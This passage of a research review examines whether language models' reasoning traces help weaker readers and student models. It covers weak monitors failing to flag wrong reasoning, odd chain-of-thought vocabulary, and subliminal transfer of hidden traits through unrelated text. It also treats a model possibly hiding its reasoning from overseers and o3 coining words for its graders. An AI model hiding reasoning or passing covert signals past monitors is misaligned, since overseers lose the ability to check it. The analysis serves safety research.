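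The limit may not fully explain QwQ's results. Its MATH traces averaged only 1,311 tokens, so unless that average leaves out unfinished traces, the grading program may have failed to extract many of its answers. Either way, QwQ's failed traces on MATH helped weak readers more than any other writer's failed traces did, which suggests that many of those traces weren't wrong. Both QwQ and OpenReasoning have high transfer scores, so understating their accuracy makes the correlation more negative.

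The choice of problems may have the same effect. Roytburg and colleagues write that they tested only traces for problems that all 12 writers solved. But their check for stated answers, which lists the same overall scores, covers 49,991 correct traces on MATH alone, about the total number of correct solutions from all 12 writers. If the main scores also include every correct trace, OpenReasoning's first place on GPQA is based on only the 29% of questions it got right, which were presumably easier than average. GPT-OSS-120B's score would be based on 70% of the questions, including many harder ones.

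### Length and stated answers

Length predicts transfer much better than accuracy does. The pooled correlation between length and transfer is +0.68. Unlike the correlation for accuracy, it holds within every task, at +0.83 on MATH and GPQA and +0.69 on the LSAT.

This could mean that longer traces spell out more steps, but padding can also raise the score. Suppose a derivation takes 20 sentences, ending with the answer, and a weak reader can finish it after seeing the first 15. The reader succeeds with roughly the last quarter of the prefixes, so the score is about 25%. If another writer adds 20 sentences of double-checking to the same derivation, those 15 sentences become only 37.5% of the trace, and the score rises to about 62% even though the derivation is no easier to follow.

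Roytburg and colleagues try to rule out length as the explanation by predicting each score from length and keeping the residual, the part length doesn't predict. Ranking by the residual correlates with the original ranking at +0.73, which they take as evidence that transfer utility measures something besides length. But a score always correlates with its own residual. For an ordinary linear fit, the correlation is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and length. Here r is 0.685, which gives the reported 0.73, even if the residual is pure noise. The two rankings also agree less within MATH and GPQA, at about +0.4.

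Another check cuts the GPQA traces by share of tokens instead of sentences, and the rankings again agree well, at about +0.8. This accounts for writers whose sentences are unusually long. Readers still see different amounts of text, because half of a 5,000-token trace is far longer than half of a 700-token one. Giving every reader the same number of tokens, say the first 500, would be a better test.

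Removing stated answers is more informative. The researchers built detectors for answer leakage and rescored the writers using only prefixes that contained no answer. In the padding example, this makes the two scores equal because it excludes everything after the twentieth sentence. In the real traces, the answer typically first appeared 87% to 89% of the way through.

Kimi-K2 fell the most, from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA, and from first to fourth on the LSAT. Much of its lead therefore came from prefixes that already contained the answer. OpenReasoning-32B ranked first on all three tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed second or third, so their long traces seem to contain steps that weak readers can use. The detectors made some errors, scoring between 0.70 and 0.82 on hand-labeled sentences by F1, a measure that combines missed leaks and false alarms.

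This rescoring also gives the headline claim its best support. The correlation between accuracy and answer-free transfer, using the averages over the three tasks, is −0.37 instead of −0.17. But the GPT-OSS models again account for the negative correlation, and without them it is +0.09.

The researchers also ranked writers on traces that led to wrong answers, and these rankings correlated with those on right traces at +0.64 to +0.81. If high-scoring writers merely made their answers easy to copy, their wrong traces should have misled weak readers the most. The comparison is imperfect because each writer failed a different set of problems, but it is evidence that copying isn't the whole explanation.

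### Missing steps or a private code?

Weak models have great difficulty using GPT-OSS-120B's traces, perhaps because the traces are so compact. On MATH they average 581 tokens, compared with 4,471 for OpenReasoning-32B, and fewer than 5% of their sentences nearly repeat an earlier one. Traces this compact may well skip steps that GPT-OSS-120B can do internally. But readers would also score low if the traces were written in a private code, and the main results can't separate the two explanations because none of the readers belongs to the GPT-OSS family.

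GPT-OSS-20B, whose traces transfer poorly in the 12-model comparison, was also one of the three strong writers in Pal and colleagues' trace swap. Of the three writers' traces, its traces helped the 1.5-billion-parameter reader least and the 7-billion-parameter reader most. If GPT-OSS-20B wrote in a private code, both readers should have struggled, since neither is related to GPT-OSS, whereas missing steps should mainly hurt the weaker reader. The results therefore suggest missing steps, though with 100 problems per score, the differences could be chance.

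Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) find that strong readers can use a frontier model's compact traces with almost no loss, while weaker readers benefit only partly. They also find that these traces leave out elementary steps.

Skipping steps isn't unique to reinforcement learning either. *Mind the Gap* notes that gaps arise naturally in solutions written by experts and textbook writers, who leave out what seems obvious to them. Length alone doesn't show where the gaps are. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes more than four times as much as either Gemma model, yet its traces help weak readers slightly less. Roytburg and colleagues didn't run the direct test of restoring the missing steps in GPT-OSS-120B's traces.

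They did find a modest advantage for related models. They repeated the test on the same problems with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader instead of Phi-3-Mini. On 151 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored 33 points higher than Phi-3-Mini with traces from four Qwen-based writers and 24 points higher with traces from the other eight. On GPQA, the differences were 17 and 13 points. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because the three writers with the highest average transfer scores were all in the group of eight, which left that group less room to improve. Phi-3-Mini already scored 75% on the MATH problems with its best writer, so the most Qwen2.5-14B could gain there was 25 points. A shared style could also explain the advantage without any hidden content. We can't infer much about GPT-OSS from either explanation, because the advantage concerns Qwen models.

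### Can weak models spot wrong reasoning?

A weak model may also have to check a stronger one, for instance as a cheap monitor. Roytburg and colleagues showed weak monitors a problem and a complete trace and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures on problems that most writers got wrong. To make the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to the final answer. The comparison covers all 12 writers except OpenReasoning-32B.

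A monitor's precision is the share of the traces it flags that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong traces that it flags. F1 combines the two.

On MATH, Phi-3-Mini checked traces better when they came from writers with higher first-order transfer utility. The correlation between a writer's transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's F1 was +0.85 for inserted errors and +0.81 for natural ones, or +0.75 and +0.58 after controlling for length. Phi-3-Mini flagged 81% of DeepSeek-R1's naturally occurring wrong traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

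The other monitors give less consistent results. With OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation was +0.84 for inserted errors but only +0.14 for natural ones. The correlations for Llama-3.2-1B mean little because it did no better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect traces equal weight, was 0.40 for inserted errors and 0.50 for natural ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

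On the LSAT, transfer utility predicted fewer false alarms but not more errors caught. With inserted errors, its correlation with Phi-3-Mini's precision was +0.82, or +0.73 after controlling for length. Its correlation with recall was −0.32. Perhaps a monitor that can follow a correct argument is less likely to flag it by mistake, even if it can't find a subtle error in an incorrect one. With natural errors, the correlation with F1 fell from +0.59 to +0.08 after controlling for length.

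No such link remained on GPQA after the same control. Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy there was only 0.54 to 0.57, so it could hardly tell right from wrong, whichever model wrote the trace. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking graduate-level science requires facts that the monitor can't infer from the trace. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a prefix's usefulness depended on the task and the reader's competence as well as on the text.

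The GPQA results also suggest that when a trace is easy to continue, a weak reader may follow bad reasoning as readily as good reasoning if it lacks the knowledge to tell them apart. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest transfer scores of the 11 writers on this task, but Phi-3-Mini flagged none of Kimi-K2's natural failures and only 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's.

Roytburg and colleagues caution that all these results are correlations, so rewriting a trace to raise its transfer utility might not make its errors easier to find. They also didn't test people, whose needs may differ from those of small models.

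### Reward models don't favor transferable traces

A reward model is trained to score the quality of text, and developers use the scores to rank responses or train other models. If traces that weak models can follow scored higher, training with those scores would also help other readers. Roytburg and colleagues tested two general reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from Skywork, and a Qwen process reward model, which scores individual steps.

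On 1,761 problems that all 12 writers had solved, the three reward models' scores were almost unrelated to first-order transfer utility. The correlations ranged from about −0.09 to +0.02 across individual traces, and from −0.09 to −0.05 when the scores were averaged by writer and task. Skywork's scores correlated with second-order transfer utility at +0.44, but that measure is highest for short traces, so Skywork's model may just score shorter traces higher.

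Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that current RLVR's objective is incomplete. The experiment doesn't test RLVR directly, because RLVR doesn't use a reward model. But it suggests that adding one of these reward models to RLVR wouldn't make up for the lack of a reward for helping other readers.

Part of the difficulty may be that a step's wording doesn't show how useful it is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares two similar remarks from a model's attempt at a geometry problem. In one, the model suspects an error in its setup of the problem. In the other, it suspects the coordinates of a particular point. The first remark didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Models used as judges were poor at identifying such decisive steps from the text. Training a model to identify them helped a great deal with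 traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones, which are the kind used to compute transfer utility. These experiments measured how much a step helped the model that wrote it, so predicting how much it would help a weaker model could be harder still.

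## Strange wording and signals that only related models pick up

GPT-OSS-120B's traces give weak models trouble, probably because they skip steps. Some other traces are hard for anyone to follow. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that includes the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". If text like this helps o3 but no unrelated reader, it would be the clearest case of writer-specific content so far. But it could also be useless to o3. In at least one other model, similar gibberish probably came from a fault in the software running the model.

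### Illegible traces and a faulty host

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined traces from 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models wrote much more legibly. Traces became less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones trained in the same way. In the R1 experiment, the reader was another model, GPT-4o, which scored each trace for illegibility.

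To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. The cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later, and cutting an ordinary trace short would lower accuracy too, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the illegible text. Deleting only the illegible passages, or cutting legible traces at the same points for comparison, would be a better test. But neither would show that the text is private unless an outside reader also tried to use it.

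The R1 result depended on which company hosted the model. Anyone can download R1, and several companies sell access to it. Jose's requests went to a host called Targon. A later re-run used the same code and the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, but sent the requests to a host called Novita.

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
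| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

If we treat the 300 attempts as independent, the rise in correct answers is about one standard error and the fall in incorrect answers is about three, so the fall is much less likely to be chance. On questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions. A useful private language should not make a model worse at the task, so the most likely explanation is that Targon set R1 up badly. Both hosts apparently ran R1 with its weights compressed to 8-bit numbers, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference.

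The re-run convinced Jose that faulty hosting had contaminated the R1 result. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. Jose still defended the finding that models get some use out of illegible text and thought, though not confidently, that the Qwen results depended less on the host. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, more legible traces were hardly more likely to be correct overall.

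Jose's main argument was that illegible reasoning could help a model even if clear reasoning would have helped it more. The re-run can't rule this out, because it compares gibberish with clear reasoning, not with a trace that lacks the gibberish. Still, R1's gibberish is now poor evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model's writing.

### What o3's odd words might be doing

Hosting faults can't easily explain o3, because OpenAI's own researchers have published transcripts with the same odd vocabulary. 1a3orn lists six possible causes and, for three of them, predicts what should happen if someone removed the odd words:

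| Explanation | If the odd words were removed |
|---|---|
| Useful shorthand: words take on new meanings that help the model reason | Accuracy falls a great deal |
| By-product: the words happened to appear in successful attempts, so training reinforced them | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all |
| Repetition that clears the context: filler pushes a failed approach further back, so the model can try another | Accuracy falls somewhat |

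Only the first would clearly put an outside reader at a disadvantage. Wording that is just a by-product has no meaning for that reader to miss, and filler that breaks up a stuck line of thought might work for any model that continues the trace.

The other three explanations are that the model is hiding its reasoning from people, that its language has drifted at random, and that two learned habits are clashing. 1a3orn gives evidence against deliberate hiding. In its traces, o3 used "marinade" less often on alignment tests, where it has more reason to expect someone to check its reasoning, than on science puzzles. The word was 6,943 times as common as in ordinary text on the alignment tests and 8,344 times as common on the puzzles.

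Removing the odd words would not settle the question by itself. In a reply to 1a3orn, Jose predicted that accuracy would fall slightly, because the words may trigger useful internal computation even if they mean nothing. Jose also pointed out that removing them leaves the model with unfamiliar text, which could lower accuracy too. Replacing the odd words with other filler of the same length would help separate these causes.

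There is some direct evidence that words changed meaning while o3 was learning to solve problems. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" during part of that training. The model rarely used them at first, but later used them more often and increasingly to refer to whatever might be grading or overseeing it from outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these words because each looks normal in a sentence.

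This could mislead a reader who takes "scoreboard" literally. But people worked out the words' meanings from the surrounding text, and another model might too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya didn't test whether the new meanings made o3 more accurate, so the change could be shorthand or drift.

The endless repetition seems to have a different source. In the replies to 1a3orn's later post, *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), a researcher who worked on the o3 transcripts attributes most loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" to safety training, which came after the training on problem solving. If so, o3's strangest text is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding a model for its own accuracy. The earlier training had a milder effect, giving ordinary words altered meanings.

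Accuracy rewards can still reinforce nonsense. According to Meta's report on its code model CWM, quoted in another reply to 1a3orn, gibberish becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning because it usually lowers the reward, but it can become more common later, when some attempts that contain it happen to succeed. The by-product explanation predicts this.

GPT-5's traces contain a simpler kind of filler, long rows of dots. One of the replies notes that nearly every block in the excerpts published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has exactly 16 dots. The model can't be using blocks of constant length to keep count of anything, although METR had shortened some of the excerpts.

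### Shorthand borrowed from people

DeepSeek V3.2's traces look more like a useful shorthand. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model starts with fairly complete sentences, then drops verbs and the spaces after commas. DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty, which could suggest that it had invented a compressed language.

*The unintelligibility is ours* finds that the model's shorthand often saves no tokens. "Dog" is one token, while the abbreviation "Dg" is two. "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model also occasionally switches to Chinese, and in one trace it wrote a wrong character with the same pronunciation (*dào*) as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, which a model doesn't do. Both habits most likely come from people's rough notes in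 the training data.

If that is right, models from other families should handle such text well, because they have learned from similar notes. The abbreviations are also easy to follow, since the trace defines them before using them. But this argument is about where the style comes from. 1a3orn looked at hundreds of traces from several open models without testing how well other models could use them, and a person's private notes can also be hard for others to read.

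Some newer models mix languages more often. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes measurements by Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group. According to an excerpt in the replies to *The unintelligibility is ours*, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences, and that they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into loops. A model that knows both languages could probably read these passages without the trouble a monolingual person would have.

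Readable traces also don't prove that training for accuracy leaves a model's language unchanged. According to one of the same replies, Anthropic directly rewarded or penalized the text of Claude's reasoning in models before Claude 4.5, and later models started out by learning from those earlier models' traces. This may partly explain why Claude's traces were easier to read in Jose's comparison.

### Useful traces that describe the wrong problem

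Strange-looking text may be useless, and even text that makes sense may be useful for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation's intermediate state from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is what a person understands when reading the same tokens as English. A model could store its progress in words that mean something else to us.

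In an extreme case, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Semantics*) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. Before each path, the training data contained a record of the search by A*, a standard method that keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the most promising one next. Every line of the record is a definite operation, so a program can check whether a model's trace follows A* correctly.

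The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a record of a search through a different maze, and the answers stayed correct. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved. Wilson mazes have no loops, random-wall mazes have randomly placed walls, and the cave mazes used in the second test have open chambers.

| Training data | Wilson mazes | Cave mazes |
|---|---|---|
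| Wilson mazes, paths only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, shuffled traces | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 62.1 |
| Random-wall mazes, shuffled traces | 45.8 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled traces did as well as the others or better, even though none of the traces they produced was a valid search of the maze they were given. Such a trace would mislead an outside reader who trusted it, because it describes a search of a different maze.

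Imitating the shuffled traces can't have taught the models a private code for storing facts about a maze, because those traces have no connection to their mazes. Two simpler explanations remain. Writing thousands of tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, and predicting so many search steps during training may teach it how mazes work in general. Researchers could distinguish between these by making the trained models answer without a trace. If accuracy held up, the benefit would have come from training, not from writing a trace at test time.

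Valmeekam and colleagues also trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. The model that had learned from correct traces on random-wall mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on those mazes, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. So training on accuracy alone can make a model more accurate while making its reasoning less valid. The corresponding Wilson model, however, improved from 79.9% to 89.6% while its valid share barely changed, from 97.1% to 98.2%.

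The validity test is strict because one illegal operation makes the whole trace invalid, even though the trace might still show another reader most of the route. These models were also never trained on human language, which is the main thing that keeps a language model's reasoning close to ordinary text. But the researchers report largely similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on human language.

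Other evidence suggests that language models rely on more than extra computation. As the first section described, a Claude base model that counted to 3,000 before answering did poorly. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) makes a closer comparison by keeping the text realistic. The researchers collected 128 traces with their answers and replaced each trace with five of similar length that the model had written for other questions. The average probability of the original answer fell in every model they tested.

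That rules out the idea that these models treat their traces purely as filler. It doesn't show that they use the words in their ordinary sense, because the swap would also remove a private code. A trace from another question often supports a different answer, so it could lower the probability by misleading the model as well as by removing useful information.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

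The best evidence that a text can affect related models differently comes from experiments on training. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a typical experiment:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
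3. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student starts from the same model, without the prompt about cats, and learns to imitate the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often after this training, even though the training data never contained the word. Cloud and colleagues found that traits could also pass through reasoning traces. They didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

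The effect can involve skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. It wrote answers to a set of general instructions, and the original model then trained on those answers. The student's letter counting improved by 16.8 percentage points, or by 32.5 when training changed only its attention layers. A control student that trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions didn't improve.

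Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an Nvidia model from another family, gained nothing from the same kind of training. It scored 9.5% after learning from the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after learning from the unskilled teacher's. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it was capable of the task.

This is close to the pattern that writer-specific content should produce, since the same text helps a related model and not an unrelated one. But the two students started at different levels (Qwen scored about 27% and Nemotron 9.8%). More importantly, training the students to imitate the text changed their weights, while a model that answers from a trace keeps its weights fixed. These experiments don't show that reading the teacher's answers would have helped either model count letters.

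### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights. In a toy version, a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its preference for cats is u, and the number it writes is u + v.

Training the teacher to like cats raises its u to 0.2, so the number it writes rises to 0.2. A student with the same structure is then trained to write 0.2. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each by 0.1. The increase in u makes the student like cats more, even though it was trained only on the number.

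Another student is built differently, and its number is v − u. To write 0.2, it raises v by 0.1 and lowers u by 0.1, which makes it *less* fond of cats. The teacher's number is the same in both cases, but the two students' weights connect that number to the trait differently.

In a real network, these connections depend on the starting weights. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ. If a student with the same starting weights takes one small step toward these outputs, using squared error as its loss, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

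Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation, the student never moves against the teacher's change. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The guaranteed overlap can be too small to matter in practice. The argument covers one tiny step toward the teacher's full outputs, whereas a real student takes many steps and trains only on the tokens the teacher sampled. It also shows only that a shared start is enough under these conditions, so models with different starts could still develop similar connections by learning from similar data.

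*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation for why the signal is fragile. On this account, the teacher turns its trait into tiny shifts in the numbers, much as a random network would, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the trait from those shifts. The shifts have no meaning of their own, so shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys them.

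### Does it require the same base model?

Experiments published in 2026 gave conflicting results on whether only related models pick up these signals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a fondness for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between OLMo and Qwen models. With OLMo as the teacher, Qwen students named all three animals less often than they had before training. With Qwen as the teacher, the largest rise in how often OLMo students named an animal was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, while the rate for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. The researchers conclude that the traits didn't transfer.

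*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varies one shared property at a time and reaches a different conclusion. In its experiments, subliminal learning did not require the models to have the same starting weights, training data, data order, size or architecture. Transfer between different models could work better in one direction than in the other. The experiments used base models, while most earlier work used models also trained to chat.

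The studies also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Many use LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The rank of these matrices controls how complicated a change they can make. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, close to the original model's 8.9%. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect didn't depend on LoRA.

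The student's prompt also mattered. At rank 32, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard prompt used during training, which introduces the model as Qwen. An effect this sensitive could easily appear in one laboratory's set-up and not in another's, so a failure to transfer between two model families may partly reflect the settings. On current evidence, a shared base model makes subliminal learning much more likely but doesn't seem to be strictly necessary.

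### Does the exact wording matter?

If paraphrasing destroys subliminal signals, we can use it to test whether similar signals help a model reason. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* used this approach. As the first section described, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model did about equally well whether it learned from an early Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics traces or from paraphrases of them.

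The printed examples show that the paraphrases changed more than word order. In one, the original trace correctly gives csc 330° as −2 and then starts a double-check. The paraphrase gives the same result but follows it with "This is wrong." The model still learned to reason well from paraphrases like this one, so it probably didn't need a signal that depended on the original phrasing.

Four weaker base models gave similar results. They scored much lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, but it made little difference whether they had learned from original traces or paraphrases. For one of them, random words were also deleted from the traces. Removing 5% lowered accuracy slightly and removing 20% lowered it a lot, again with no significant difference between the two kinds of trace. If the originals had contained a code that depended on exact words, deleting words should have lowered accuracy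 more for them than for the paraphrases.

This is good evidence against a large hidden contribution from wording, but it has limits. Each score on the main test comes from 1,500 samples, so a difference of two or three points could go unnoticed. The paraphrasing model might have preserved part of a code without recognizing it. The post also raises the possibility that a code helped the original model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, and that those methods could then work without it.

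A reply to the post suggests testing this more directly by paraphrasing each block of the original model's reasoning as the model writes it, so that the model has to continue from the paraphrase. But dividing the reasoning into blocks already lowered accuracy by 7% without any paraphrasing, so a further drop would be hard to interpret.

All the students in the paraphrase test learned from the text, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, and all were Anthropic models. The test shows that one early model's wording wasn't very important for mathematics. It is still unclear whether the same is true of a model like o3, whose vocabulary is much stranger.

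### The missing comparison

A short forum proposal, *There might be a canary for chain of thought illegibility*, suggests looking for pairs of models that each do better with their own trace than with the other's. This is the own-trace advantage from the section on complete traces. The trace swaps in that section showed almost no such advantage, but they didn't focus on traces with strange wording.

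Such an advantage could also come from a familiar style. To separate style from writer-specific content, researchers would need two readers from different families, one of them the writer's own, that score equally well without a trace and with a solution from a trusted source. Both would answer from the writer's odd passages and from a plain rewording by a third model that keeps every step. If G is the gain a trace gives a reader, the quantity to measure is

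[G(related, original) − G(related, reworded)] − [G(unrelated, original) − G(unrelated, reworded)]

If the rewording is merely awkward, it should hurt both readers about equally, and the two effects should cancel out. A clearly positive result would mean the original wording helped the related reader in a way that the other reader couldn't use. A third version, with the odd words replaced by neutral filler of the same length, would show whether the odd words helped either reader.

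No experiment described here makes this comparison. Jose tested models on their own traces, the paraphrase test used only Anthropic's models, and *Beyond Owls* compared students that differed in ability and learned from text unrelated to the task. The comparison would also need far more questions than most trace swaps have used. If accuracies are near 50% and scores are independent, the estimated advantage has a standard error of 2 percentage points with 2,500 questions, which is enough to detect an advantage of about 5 points. With 100 questions, the standard error is 10 points.

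## Training a student model on another model's reasoning

Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's reasoning traces because this is one of the cheapest ways to improve the small model's reasoning. If the traces mainly helped the model that wrote them, student models should learn little from them, especially students from other model families.

### How a student learns from traces

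First, a teacher model writes traces and answers for a set of problems, and a program usually throws out those with wrong answers. The student then trains on the rest. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, give the standard loss for one example:

L = −Σ log P_s(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the problem, y_t is the teacher's token at position t, y_<t is everything the teacher wrote before it, and P_s is the student's probability. Training adjusts the student's weights to make L smaller.

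Suppose the student gives four of the teacher's tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 3.00 + 0.22 = 4.02. About three quarters of that comes from the third token, which the student was least likely to write.

During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but when it later solves a problem alone, it continues from its own. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) explain in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* that small differences in style add up over a long trace until the student reaches situations absent from its training data. If each line has a 1% chance of leading to such a situation, only about 13% of 200-line traces avoid one. The student has mostly seen correct reasoning, so it may not have learned to recover.

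Distillation is a harder test than reading one trace. A reader who gets "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" only has to add two numbers. A student model has to learn to split up other multiplications by itself, choose when to do so, and carry out every step. It can fail at this even if it can follow each of the teacher's traces.

A student's success after training also doesn't directly measure how legible the traces were to it. The maze models in the previous section learned well from traces that described the wrong mazes, and in subliminal learning a student picks up traits that are never mentioned in the text.

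### Small students and long traces

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on teachers' solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set, keeping only problems that both teachers in a comparison solved. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with solutions from a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

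| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
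| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small-model learnability gap. They report a similar gap for large teachers, but the evidence is weaker because both 3B students did slightly better with the large teacher.

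Some of these differences are tiny. Two of the five benchmarks, AIME and AMC, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The 8B Llama scored about 7 points below the 3B Llama after training on the large teacher's solutions, which suggests that something other than the student's capacity affected that result.

The long and short traces came from different teachers, so they differed in style as well as length. Still, the larger students' results suggest that QwQ's long traces can help other models. The 8B and 70B Llama models, which come from a different family than QwQ, gained 3.7 and 3.8 points more from its long traces than from the short ones.

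Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models struggle partly because they don't know enough about the subject. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has as many parameters as the ordinary 1.5B model but much more mathematical training, and its gap was much smaller, so size may not be the real obstacle.

Small students also have trouble finishing their answers. The 3B Qwen student averaged 3,385 tokens per answer after training on long traces, compared with 576 after training on short ones. In the paper's example, it kept repeating thoughts and never stopped.

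Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, found the same problem in students with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. To make the teachers, they blended the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in six proportions. As the blend shifted toward short answers, the students' accuracy rose, mostly because more of their answers finished before the length limit. Among finished answers, accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations of teacher pair and student, though the answers that finished after long-trace training were probably to easier problems.

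Students scored lower after training than before it in 41 of the 54 cases, and in six of nine combinations even with the pure short-answer teacher. Some of the drop therefore comes from training such small models on another model's solutions, however short those solutions are.

Li, Yue and colleagues propose mixing long and short traces. Training on one part long traces to four parts short ones raised the 3B Qwen student to 45.9% and the 3B Llama student to 35.1%, both higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8% and 34.7%. The researchers chose this ratio because it did best on the same five benchmarks, so the Qwen gains may be slightly too high. Still, the improvement from adding long traces to short ones suggests that the long traces contained something the small students could use.

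### Eleven teachers and five students

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers much more broadly. Eleven reasoning models each solved 5,000 mathematics problems three times, and the researchers trained five base models separately on each teacher's traces. The table gives each teacher's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, followed by the accuracy of its students, from smallest to largest.

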